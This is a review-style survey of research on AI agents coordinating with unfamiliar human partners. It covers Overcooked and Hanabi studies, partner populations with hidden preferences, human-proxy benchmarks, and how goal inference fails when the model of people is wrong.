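Participants earned a bonus for each soup, but in three of the five kitchens they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think people wanted a partner they could predict. The agent could satisfy a preference without inferring it because participants chose its settings, but those settings controlled only how it divided the work.

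### The designer's list of events

The short, handmade list of events reflects assumptions about what people might care about. Yu and colleagues' list covers ingredients, dishes, soups and deliveries. It has no event for standing too close to the other cook, so no simulated partner minds being crowded. The weights also reflect assumptions. In Distant Tomato, a partner can like picking up tomatoes or be indifferent to it but can't dislike it, and the researchers used different weights in the other kitchens. Adding up event counts also makes the fifth tomato soup as attractive as the first, so representing a taste for variety would require a separate event.

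The usual reply is that this theory requires much weaker assumptions than a full model of people. The designer doesn't have to collect data, say how common each preference is, or predict anyone's next move. Including a useless event mostly wastes training time, whereas a false assumption in a planning agent can mislead it during every game. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for people who don't adapt, some distribution of hidden rewards would produce an agent almost as good as one trained on the true range of human behaviour. But the proof allows any reward function, so it doesn't show that a short list of events with random weights would do nearly as well, and omitting an event from the list can still leave the agent unprepared.

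Distant Tomato has 11 events, each with two or three possible weights, which gives about 35,000 combinations. Yu and colleagues sampled 36 of them. They describe the computation needed to build a varied pool as a major limitation, along with the knowledge needed to choose the events.

### Biased partners as a test

Researchers have also used partners with preferences to test agents. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate up to 194 candidate partners for each kitchen and select at most 30. To prevent sabotage, they keep the task reward in every partner's objective and assign weights to at most three events. They also discard any partner that can't deliver a soup even with a teammate trained specifically to work with that partner.

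Two partners can behave differently and still need the same help, so the selection favours partners who call for different best responses. To account for how good each partner is, best-response proximity divides the agent's score with a partner by the score of the best response to that partner. An agent that scores 60 where the best response scores 80 gets 0.75, and one that scores 90 where the best response scores 180 gets 0.5. The overall score is the average of the middle half of these results.

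To check the test against people, Wang and colleagues collected valid data from 145 participants in two kitchens. They ranked five agents by their scores with people, then compared that ranking with the rankings from three sets of artificial partners. A correlation of 1 means the order was identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
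| Imitated humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With only five agents per kitchen, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

HSP came first in 13 of the benchmark's 27 Overcooked comparisons, more than any other method. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HSP had an advantage because it builds its training partners in much the same way as they build the test partners. In the human study, HSP came first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring. In a football task, it scored 0.80, while the other population methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81. Wang and colleagues also accept that the events need careful design and may not represent the partners an agent will meet.

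### Newer sources of variety

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compares three populations of training partners for an ordinary best-response agent. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent scored 640 after training with partners that had preferences, 336 with a maximum-entropy population and 289 with an FCP population. The differences were smaller in the other three kitchens. The test partners again had the same kind of preferences as the partners in the first population. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the choice of population mattered much less for an agent that also estimated its partner's type during play. The paper's study with 119 people compared ways of using a population, so it doesn't show which population best prepares an agent to work with humans.

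Goel and colleagues use a more systematic version of the method to build partners for an agent based on a language model. They sort preferences into three groups (logistics, cooking and ingredient sourcing) and train four partners per group by varying two of the weights.

*PopGen* replaces the designer's list with a language model, which describes many ways someone might play, keeps the most realistic and distinct, and writes a program for each. The paper also found a weakness in specifying partners by rewards. From the same descriptions, the model wrote both programs to act as partners and reward functions to train other partners. It then judged, from screenshots and game records, that the programs behaved as described 66 per cent of the time and the reward-trained partners 43 per cent. Agents that practised with the programs also scored higher with new artificial partners in all four test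 environments.

An agent can learn to work around onion carriers by training with a program that always carries onions. However, the program has no goal, so there is no hidden reward that a designer could later ask the agent to help maximize. The researchers have not yet tested the method with people.

Partners can also differ in what they can do. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) gives simulated partners limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. Agents trained with these partners matched the strongest alternatives in cross-play, but a study with people has not yet been done.

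## What tests with people and their recorded play show

Researchers have run many studies with people since 2019, but most compare one way of training agents with another instead of comparing inference with robust training. An early study in Overcooked seemed to show that agents had to learn about people.

### The 2019 Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in the five standard kitchens and kept about 16 games for each kitchen. They divided each kitchen's games into two sets and trained an imitator of human play on each set. One imitator was a practice partner for the agents, and the other was the human proxy used to test them. Because of this split, an agent couldn't do well just by learning the quirks of the program used to test it.

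Agents trained by self-play, and agents from a population that had learned together, did badly with the proxy and struggled to match a plain imitator in the same role. An agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better, but not as well as one that had practised with the proxy itself.

The researchers also tested planning agents in the two kitchens where the computation was manageable. One planner, which expected its partner to carry out half of the best joint plan, scored far below its potential, largely because the proxy moved more slowly than expected. A planner that could look up the proxy's actual next move did well, but one that used the first imitator as its model of the proxy got stuck in loops and could do much worse. The model's error was fairly small, since both imitators had learned from people playing in the same kitchen, but it was enough to cause this. The researchers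 had also removed all randomness from the imitators' choices to keep the computation manageable, which probably made loops more likely.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with only one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it significantly outscored both self-play (p = 0.01) and the population (p < 0.01), but by less than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around inflexible agents. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents would take only one route to the serving counter, and people learned to keep out of the way, which the proxy couldn't learn to do.

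Later work has upheld the finding that plain self-play prepares an agent poorly for people, but not the finding that the agent needs recordings of them. Fictitious Co-Play, a population method, used no human data and still outscored an agent trained with models that imitate humans, although the GAMMA study later found the reverse.

### Unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. An imitator behaves more erratically than a trained agent, so practising with one exposes an agent to more situations, and this variety might have helped whether or not the imitator resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the agents from their population had failed too, but they proposed testing it by training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Cross-environment training later did this, and its agent scored higher with real people than the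 Fictitious Co-Play agent did.

Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the failures in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and must press one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The players don't need a convention, because the bulb reveals the answer whichever button Alice presses. Self-play agents still fail with strangers because each Bob has seen only the few bulbs that his own Alice uses, rather than because of a clash of conventions. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every partner.

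When Gessler and colleagues started self-play in Overcooked from situations saved in games between different agents, the average score with separately trained partners rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, and no pairing failed completely. This identifies the problem but isn't a ready remedy, because the saved situations came from games among the same agents that later played together in the tests, and designers can't collect the situations that a real stranger will create.

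Practising with a model that imitates people doesn't solve the problem either. The agent trained this way can stall when a person leaves plates on several counters, even in the Cramped Room layout, and so can all the other agents released with the 2019 study.

Gessler and colleagues created a harder test of coordination by building kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. The table shows average scores in the simplest version of each type. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

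| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | Varied starting situations, strangers | Other-play, strangers | Fictitious Co-Play, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The informed cook pays to press a button that displays it | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| The cooks find out after each delivery whether it was right | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| The informed cook starts making the dish | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

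Practice from varied starting situations helps most in the last kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot is itself a clue. In the other two, the cooks need a signal that both understand, and no method scores nearly as high as partners who trained together. Fictitious Co-Play used a fairly small population here, so it might do better with more partners.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their experiments used only artificial partners, but the conclusion affects how to interpret the studies with people, most of which used the original kitchens or close variants. A high score in these kitchens shows that an agent can recover from unexpected situations, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can work out what a person means or wants.

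### What people preferred in Hanabi

Hanabi is a better test of whether an agent understands what people mean. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules based on common human conventions. Participants didn't know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied.

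The two agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but when participants compared the agents directly, they favoured SmartBot on every question except mental workload, where opinion was split. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player.

Some people preferred SmartBot even though they had scored far higher with the other-play agent. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with other-play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

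The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated other-play much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to have a particular meaning, so they are more likely to notice when a partner ignores that meaning. SmartBot was programmed with some of these meanings and didn't have to infer anything about the individual player. The study therefore compares robust training with built-in human conventions, not with inference.

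In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Unlike in the earlier study, participants gave SmartBot and other-play similar teamwork ratings, perhaps because fewer of them were experienced players. Off-belief agents were among the highest rated, so people don't necessarily dislike agents that learned without human data.

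A team's score was again only weakly correlated with how people rated the agent (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random). An agent's average score with a varied pool of other agents did not predict its rating at all. People seemed to react strongly to obvious blunders. Of the agents' card plays that participants marked as questionable, 43 per cent involved a card that the agent should have known was unplayable. Agents that more often discarded cards they knew to be playable also had lower ratings. But only eight agents took part, so any of several differences between them could explain this last correlation.

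Scores and preferences agreed more closely in an Overcooked experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez. The 59 participants compared an agent trained through self-play with an agent whose training simulated a variety of partners. The second agent scored higher, and people preferred it, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination.

### Recorded players as test partners

Studies with people are slow and hard to repeat, so some researchers test agents with better human proxies instead. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four proxies for a Hanabi benchmark called AH2AC2. They used 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, where players follow a published set of conventions.

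A network first learned to imitate the recorded players. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. The two-player imitators scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their games before this second step, and in at most 0.1 per cent after it. The finished proxies still predicted 63 per cent of players' moves in new two-player games and gave hints about as often as people did.

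Entrants to the benchmark can train with only 3,079 of the recorded games, 1,858 of them for two players. The proxies stay on the researchers' server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games. These rules stop entrants from tuning an agent to the proxies and encourage methods that need little human data. The table shows the initial two-player results. Prediction error measures how poorly an agent's choices match the moves of recorded players.

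| Agent | Human games used | Average score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Trained with an imitator | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Imitation improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | None | 9.9 | – |
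| Imitation | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| For reference: trained with an imitator of the full data | About 100,000 | 22.6 | 5.00 |

The best agent used no human data, which supports robust training. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, but Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent because of the cost. The last row shows that human data can be more valuable when there is enough of it, although that agent learned from the same recordings as the proxies. Human data therefore seems to become worthwhile between about 2,000 and 100,000 games, at least with these methods. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model from early 2025 and played only 100 games, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

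The last column shows that predicting people and cooperating with them are different skills. The plain imitator predicted human moves best but was the worst partner. The agent trained with an imitator predicted them badly but was the second-best partner. A good partner has to respond well to what people do, which can mean acting quite differently from them.

Results also depend on how researchers build the proxy. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 16.8 with the proxy in the original off-belief study and 21.0 in the study by Dizdarević and colleagues, who acknowledge that the real test of their proxies would be to have people play with them.

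### Hints about a different card

A score doesn't reveal which conventions two players share. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure how much players rely on meanings beyond the literal content of hints. Each time someone plays a card, their program calculates the probability that the play will fail, given only what the hints literally revealed and the cards in view. Over many plays, the convention gap is

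average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

If the literal information implies that 40 per cent of plays should fail but only 5 per cent do, the players must have had other information, most likely inferred from their partner's choices.

Fukushima and Puphal applied this to 425 recorded games by 155 people on hanab.live, and to off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves. The gap was 26.2 points for people, 1.6 for level 1 agents and 21.7 for level 5 agents, which rely on conventions the most. The gap does not measure skill, since the level 5 agents averaged 24.2 points per game while the people averaged 18.5.

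People and level 5 agents played almost identically in the agents' most common situation, when a player has just received a colour hint about a card and plays it. Based on the literal information alone, the agents' plays have a 41 per cent chance of failing, but fewer than 1 per cent fail. Both people and agents treat the hint as a signal to play the card.

The main difference was in hints about one card that tell the partner to play another, such as the finesse that Hanab.live players learn. In 193 cases, people played a never-hinted card immediately after a colour hint about another card. By the literal calculation, 70 per cent of those plays should have failed, but only 6 per cent did. Level 5 agents rarely made such plays. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to express these hints, however many levels of reasoning are added, because the agent interprets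 each hint as though a fixed earlier policy had chosen it.

The study looked only at people playing with people and agents playing with agents, so it doesn't show how much the difference hurts a mixed team. Its experiments on the agents suggest that losing one convention might do little harm. When the researchers stopped level 5 agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, many of those plays came one turn later and the average score fell by only two points. But blocking eight narrower situations together lowered the score by 1.8 points, more than twice the sum of the losses from blocking them one at a time. The agents could usually make up for one lost convention by using another, but not when they lost several.

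The results also raise a doubt about the AH2AC2 ranking. Imitators that Fukushima and Puphal tested kept the conventions people share with the agents but lost the ones only people use. If the benchmark's proxies have the same weakness, they are easier partners for off-belief agents than real hanab.live players would be.

### The human studies side by side

The next table covers the main studies in which people worked with the agents. "Goal known" means the agent knew the team's goal from the start.

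| Study | Task | Goal known? | Comparison | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | Training with imitated humans, self-play, population that learned together | 60 | Training with imitated humans scored highest overall |
| Hu and colleagues | Hanabi | Yes | Other-play, self-play | 20 | Other-play scored higher, 15.75 to 9.15 |
| Lim and colleagues | Overcooked-like game | Yes | Inferring the partner's subtask, ignoring the partner, human pairs | 111 | Inference added about 122 points per kitchen; human pairs scored highest |
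| Strouse and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | Fictitious Co-Play, self-play, population play, imitated humans | 114 | Fictitious Co-Play scored highest, and people preferred it |
| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | Hanabi | Yes | Other-play, handwritten rules | 29 | No clear difference in score; people preferred the rules |
| Li and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | COLE, earlier population methods | 130 | People preferred COLE on several measures |
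| Yu and colleagues | Overcooked | Scoring rule only | Hidden-Utility Self-Play, other population methods | 60 | Hidden-Utility Self-Play ranked most helpful in four of five kitchens |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | CoMeDi, other trained agents, expert human | 25 | CoMeDi scored highest |
| Wang and colleagues, *ZSC-Eval* | Overcooked | Yes | Five trained agents | 145 | Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in one kitchen and third in the other |
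| Liang and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | Populations with and without GAMMA, imitated humans | 80 | GAMMA with human data scored highest |
| Jha and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | Cross-environment training, Fictitious Co-Play, E3T | 80 | E3T scored highest; people most enjoyed working with the cross-environment agent |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, first study | Overcooked | Yes | Simulated partner variety, self-play | 59 | Variety scored higher in four of five kitchens |
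| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | Hanabi | Yes | Eight agents | 241 | Off-belief agents among the highest rated |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Overcooked variant | Yes | Population training with and without strategy inference | 119 | Strategy inference scored highest |
| Kang and colleagues | Overcooked | Yes | State blocking, other trained agents | 40 | State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens |
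| Fern and colleagues | Simulated kitchen | No | Two inferring assistants, no assistant | 12 | The assistants cut people's actions by 54 and 64 per cent |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Minecraft building | No | AssistanceZero, imitation, expert human, no assistant | 16 | AssistanceZero rated above imitation and below the expert |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Building with a robot | No | Goal inference, no inference, trained policy | 5 | Goal inference needed the fewest steps |

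Most studies in which the agent knew the goal compared training methods with each other, and few included an agent that explicitly inferred anything. Studies with a hidden goal did not compare the inferring agents with one trained with a varied population of partners. Robust training therefore has much more support from tests with people than explicit inference does, but almost all of that support comes from tasks where the agent did not need to learn what the person wanted.

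The study with 119 people comes closest to testing whether explicit inference improves population training. Its agent, TALENTS, sorts simulated partners into groups by strategy and learns how to respond to each group. During play, it keeps a weight for each group that shows how well the group explains the partner:

1. It predicts the partner's next action separately for each group.
2. When it sees the actual action, it multiplies each group's weight by exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the group gave to that action, and η controls how quickly the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
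3. It takes a small fraction α of the total weight and divides it equally among the groups. No weight can then fall below α/K, where K is the number of groups.
4. It acts as it learned to with the group that has the most weight.

If η is 1, step 2 is Bayes' rule. Step 3 lets the agent recover when a partner changes strategy. When the researchers swapped in a different artificial partner halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

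When playing with people, TALENTS scored significantly higher than GAMMA and an ordinary best response to a population. People also rated it above the ordinary best response for trust and how smoothly the team worked. This is good evidence that inference and robust training can work well together. But TALENTS infers how its partner plays rather than what the partner wants, and its training also differs from the other agents'.

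Other recent systems similarly combine the two approaches. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that infers its partner's intent and picks the most compatible of several trained responses. Yang and colleagues' agent also tracks partners it can't see. With new artificial partners, it scored 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best alternative, but it had almost no advantage in Forced Coordination.

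### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have had the same people work with both a goal-inferring agent and one trained with a population of partners. The closest is a pilot in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), in which a person and a robot arm built a small structure together from nine pieces. They could talk, but each saw only a flat picture of the finished structure from their own side, so neither knew the full goal.

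A language model predicted what the person would do for each picture they might have, then compared these predictions with what they had done. The robot used the resulting belief to plan. Five graduate students worked with this system, with a version that left out the inference, and with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on many pairs of pictures. The full system needed fewer steps than either alternative, and participants trusted it more.

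Five people are too few for a firm conclusion. The version without inference is a fair comparison because it used the same planner. The comparison with the trained policy is less informative, because that policy was trained on many goals rather than with many kinds of partner and lacked the language-model planner.

An experiment that settled the matter would have each person work with four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which:

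- one that infers the person's goal and plans around it;
- one trained as a best response to a population of partners with different goals;
- one trained with the same population that also infers the goal;
- one trained by self-play, as a baseline.

The agents would need the same simulated partners, human recordings and computing power. In training, the population agents should earn rewards based on their simulated partner's preferences, unlike the agent in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. Otherwise they could lose just because they had a different objective.

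The experimenters could give each participant a private payment for each soup, such as 10 for tomato and 4 for onion, and tell the agent these values in only half the games. If the inferring agent led only when the values were hidden, its advantage would probably come from learning the participant's goal. If it led in both conditions, better prediction of people's movements would be a more likely explanation. If the population agent did as well in both conditions, the task would not require a separate component for inferring goals.

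The first game with each agent would matter most, because after it the person and the agent are no longer strangers. A test with about 90 people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two agents if the average difference were 0.3 times its standard deviation across people. None of the hidden-goal studies in the table had more than 16 people.

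## What happens when the partner is unlike any the agent expected

An agent can work well with most people and still fail badly with someone its designers didn't foresee. If it infers goals, the person's real goal may be missing from the list of goals it considers, or the person may not choose actions the way it assumes. If it relies on training, the person may create situations the training didn't cover. Average scores are poor evidence about these failures, because a study with a few dozen people may include nobody unusual.

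### An early comparison on a simulated road

Swamy and colleagues compared their three kinds of robot in 2019, before most population methods existed. In their test, a robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with a simulated person driving behind it. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by moving into the left lane in front of the person, who will slow down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect to influence the person waits for them to pass and loses time.

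The goal-based robot treated the person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars. The black-box robot predicted the person's movements with a neural network. Both started with recordings of the person driving alone. The robot with no model of the person learned using PPO.

When the simulated driver behaved exactly as the goal-based robot assumed, that robot merged in front from the start. Its model included the driver's desire to avoid collisions, so it could predict that the driver would slow down. The black-box robot stayed behind, even after collecting more data on its own drives. Because it never tried to merge in front, it collected no data on how the driver would respond. It caught up only when the researchers gave it data from a robot that already had the best plan, and it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based robot.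 PPO used several orders of magnitude more data and still did far worse.

The researchers then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the goal-based robot's assumptions. For example, one driver had blind spots, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot did better when data was scarce. With plenty of data, the black-box robot matched it in most cases but didn't outperform it. When robots trained on the original driver were tested with the altered drivers without retraining, the goal-based robot again tended to do better.

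Some of this robustness was luck. The goal-based robot wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so it merged in front. Its planner looked only a short way ahead, and the error happened to lead it to a move that proved useful later. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform better in general if they have enough data of the right kind. The study's PPO robot also did not practise with a varied population of drivers, so the study does not test the trained agents most relevant here.

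### When a slightly wrong model of people ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much reward inference suffers when an agent is slightly wrong about how people choose. The person has a reward parameter θ\* and follows a policy π\*. The agent assumes a slightly different policy, π̃, and picks the value θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely under that policy. They measure the error in the agent's model as the divergence between π\* and π̃, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability.

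In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can badly mislead the agent. When actions are continuous, then for any assumed model, any set of recordings and any limit on divergence from the model, however small, some human policy stays within the limit in every situation but leads the agent to an estimate θ̃ whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose that people who want tomato soup are drawn to one tiny spot on the counter. This barely changes their behaviour overall, so a model that leaves it out is almost right. But if the only recording shows someone putting a plate on that spot, this is strong evidence that they want tomato soup, and an agent that doesn't know about the quirk may conclude that they want onion. The proof places the quirk exactly where the recordings are, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

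Hong and colleagues also give a condition that limits the damage. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. The formal version is that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, with a constant c that measures how sharply it curves. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between π\* and π̃,

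where the average covers the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. Many natural biases satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

They also bound the divergence itself for particular biases, though these bounds can be too loose to use. For short-sightedness, the bound is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ\*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)],

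where γ̃ and γ\* are the assumed and true discount factors. With Overcooked's six actions, a largest reward of 20, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it comes to 12,000, which rules out almost nothing. The theory is a reason to expect better human models to help, but it doesn't say when a model is good enough.

The experiments are more reassuring. In one, the agent had to infer the position of a landing pad from how ten people flew a simulated spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position shrank as the researchers moved the agent's assumed model of these people closer to an imitation of them, and no small modelling mistake caused a disastrous error.

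Misjudging only how random people are is a milder error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it just rescales the inferred reward. If the agent assumes half the cook's true β, it will infer values of 20 and 8 for the two soups instead of 10 and 4. The agent can still tell which soup the cook prefers, but it will overestimate the loss from a wrong guess and ask too many questions.

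These results are limited because Hong and colleagues assume that the right θ is among the values the agent considers, and that the agent could identify it from the data if it had the right human model. The second assumption sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward.

### Confident in a goal the person doesn't have

Suppose a cook is carrying tomatoes to a chopping board to make a salad, but the agent knows only about tomato soup and onion soup and considers them equally likely at first. At each step the cook has six possible actions. The agent assigns the action the cook takes a probability of 0.1 if the cook is making tomato soup and 0.05 if the cook is making onion soup. Both hypotheses predict the cook's actions worse than random guessing, which would give each action a probability of one sixth.

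The inverse planning formula only compares the hypotheses with each other, so each step doubles the odds in favour of tomato soup, and after eight steps they are 256 to 1. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that a model can be assigned all of the probability and still be almost arbitrarily wrong, as long as it never ruled out what happened.

One remedy is to add a hypothesis called "none of these", under which the cook appears to act at random. Another is to keep the two goals but let the agent doubt its assumption about how rational the cook is. The table shows the agent's beliefs after the same eight steps.

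| What the agent allows for | Tomato soup | Onion soup | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals, fixed rationality | 0.996 | 0.004 | – |
| Two goals, and a 10 per cent prior chance of "none of these" | 0.07 | less than 0.001 | 0.93 |
| Two goals, and an even prior chance that the cook acts at random (β = 0) | 0.504 | 0.496 | – |

In the last row, the agent is 99 per cent sure that the cook's actions have nothing to do with either soup, so its belief about the soups hardly changes. Neither remedy lets the agent work out that the cook is making a salad, but both give it a reason to stop guessing and ask.

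*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes a more general check that doesn't require a rival hypothesis. During the interaction, the agent runs a statistical test of whether its model could plausibly have produced the partner's actions, and rejects the model if not.

### Rationality as a warning light

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) tested robots that infer β during the interaction, using it to measure how far a robot should trust its own predictions. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. In some walks, people went round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. A drone that kept updating β generally stayed further from the person than drones with a fixed high or low β, and reached its destination sooner.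 When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's list, updating β saved several seconds without bringing the drone closer to them. But because the walks were recorded, the people couldn't react to the drone.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to what a person wants. Twelve people pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. When they corrected the cup's angle, which was missing from the robot's model of what people might care about, a robot with a fixed β wrongly inferred preferences about the cup's height. A robot that estimated β learned much less from these pushes and ended up closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001). When the model included the corrected feature, the two versions performed about equally well. Participants noticed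 less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated β, but they didn't feel that it understood them better.

The warning fails when a wrong goal happens to fit the partner's behaviour. In another test, people guided the robot's arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot couldn't represent. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about a laptop, because some of their movements also kept the cup away from it. The same can happen in the salad example. If the chopping board were beside the pot, the cook's steps might each have a probability of 0.3 under tomato soup, and after eight steps the agent would favour tomato soup over "none of these" by nearly 500 to 1. More varied observations help, but a longer list of goals makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit. A low β also doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong goals or the wrong idea of how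 people choose.

### Allowing for consistent habits

People can also depart from the best action in the same way every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken A four days in a row. The Boltzmann model treats each choice as independent of earlier ones, so if the goal is known, it still predicts B on the fifth day. Lowering β would only make the predicted probabilities of the three routes more equal.

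Their remedy is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single actions. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, then

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)).

The agent starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the partner. Suppose it initially assumes that 70 per cent of people habitually take B, 20 per cent A and 10 per cent C, and that people keep to their habit nine days in ten. After the partner takes A four days in a row, the agent predicts A for the next day with probability 0.90.

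An Overcooked kitchen has too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that turns a random vector into a policy, rewarding it for policies that score well and differ from one another. They train a second network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from earlier ones. In three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted real players no better than chance. The new model used no human recordings, but predicted them almost as well as a model trained to imitate recorded human play.

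Agents that practised with partners drawn from this distribution also scored higher with a human proxy than agents that practised with Boltzmann-rational partners. Adding a memory made little difference, so most of the gain seems to have come from varied practice rather than adapting during play. The distribution is, in effect, another way to generate a partner population. It covers odd ways of pursuing a known goal, so it would not help with the salad unless the designers had included salads in the reward.

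### Testing trained agents on unusual cases

Programmers use unit tests to check that a program handles particular awkward inputs. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests of this kind for Overcooked agents. Each puts the agent in a situation where a person would find the right move obvious. There are ten types, in three groups:

- Unusual situations, such as a finished soup left on a counter or the agent holding the wrong object.
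- Awkward partners, such as one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent stands in the way.
- Partners whom the agent can identify only by remembering what they have done, such as one who has stopped playing.

No trained agent scored above 65 per cent. As a check, the researchers ran the tests on a hand-built planning agent, which chooses a task and then a route. It scored 86 per cent in the first group, 95 per cent in the second and 75 per cent in the third, even though it had almost no memory. When stuck, it made random moves to avoid the kind of loop that trapped the planner in the 2019 Overcooked study. These results are some of the best evidence that planning agents handle unexpected situations better than trained ones. But the tests only include cases with a clear right answer, which suits a planner, and Knott and colleagues thought the planning agent might well score lower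 in ordinary play.

The tests also showed differences that did not appear in average scores. Agents became more robust when their practice games started from situations in recordings of human play, but their average score with a set of simulated people stayed the same or fell, so a designer looking only at the average would have rejected the change.

Training the agent with a population of imitators improved both measures compared with training it with a single imitator, but using a population of planning agents with varied habits had no effect or made the results worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that these planning agents were too diverse for the agent to learn from, and that a larger network and longer training might help.

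Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, explain why imitators can also be poor practice partners. An agent trained to maximise reward may learn to steer an imitator into situations missing from its recordings and exploit its mistakes. The researchers instead start with a skilled self-play agent and adjust it to match the recordings, so that it still plays sensibly in situations the recordings don't cover. In tests with simulated people, agents that practised with these models did better than those that practised with ordinary imitators.

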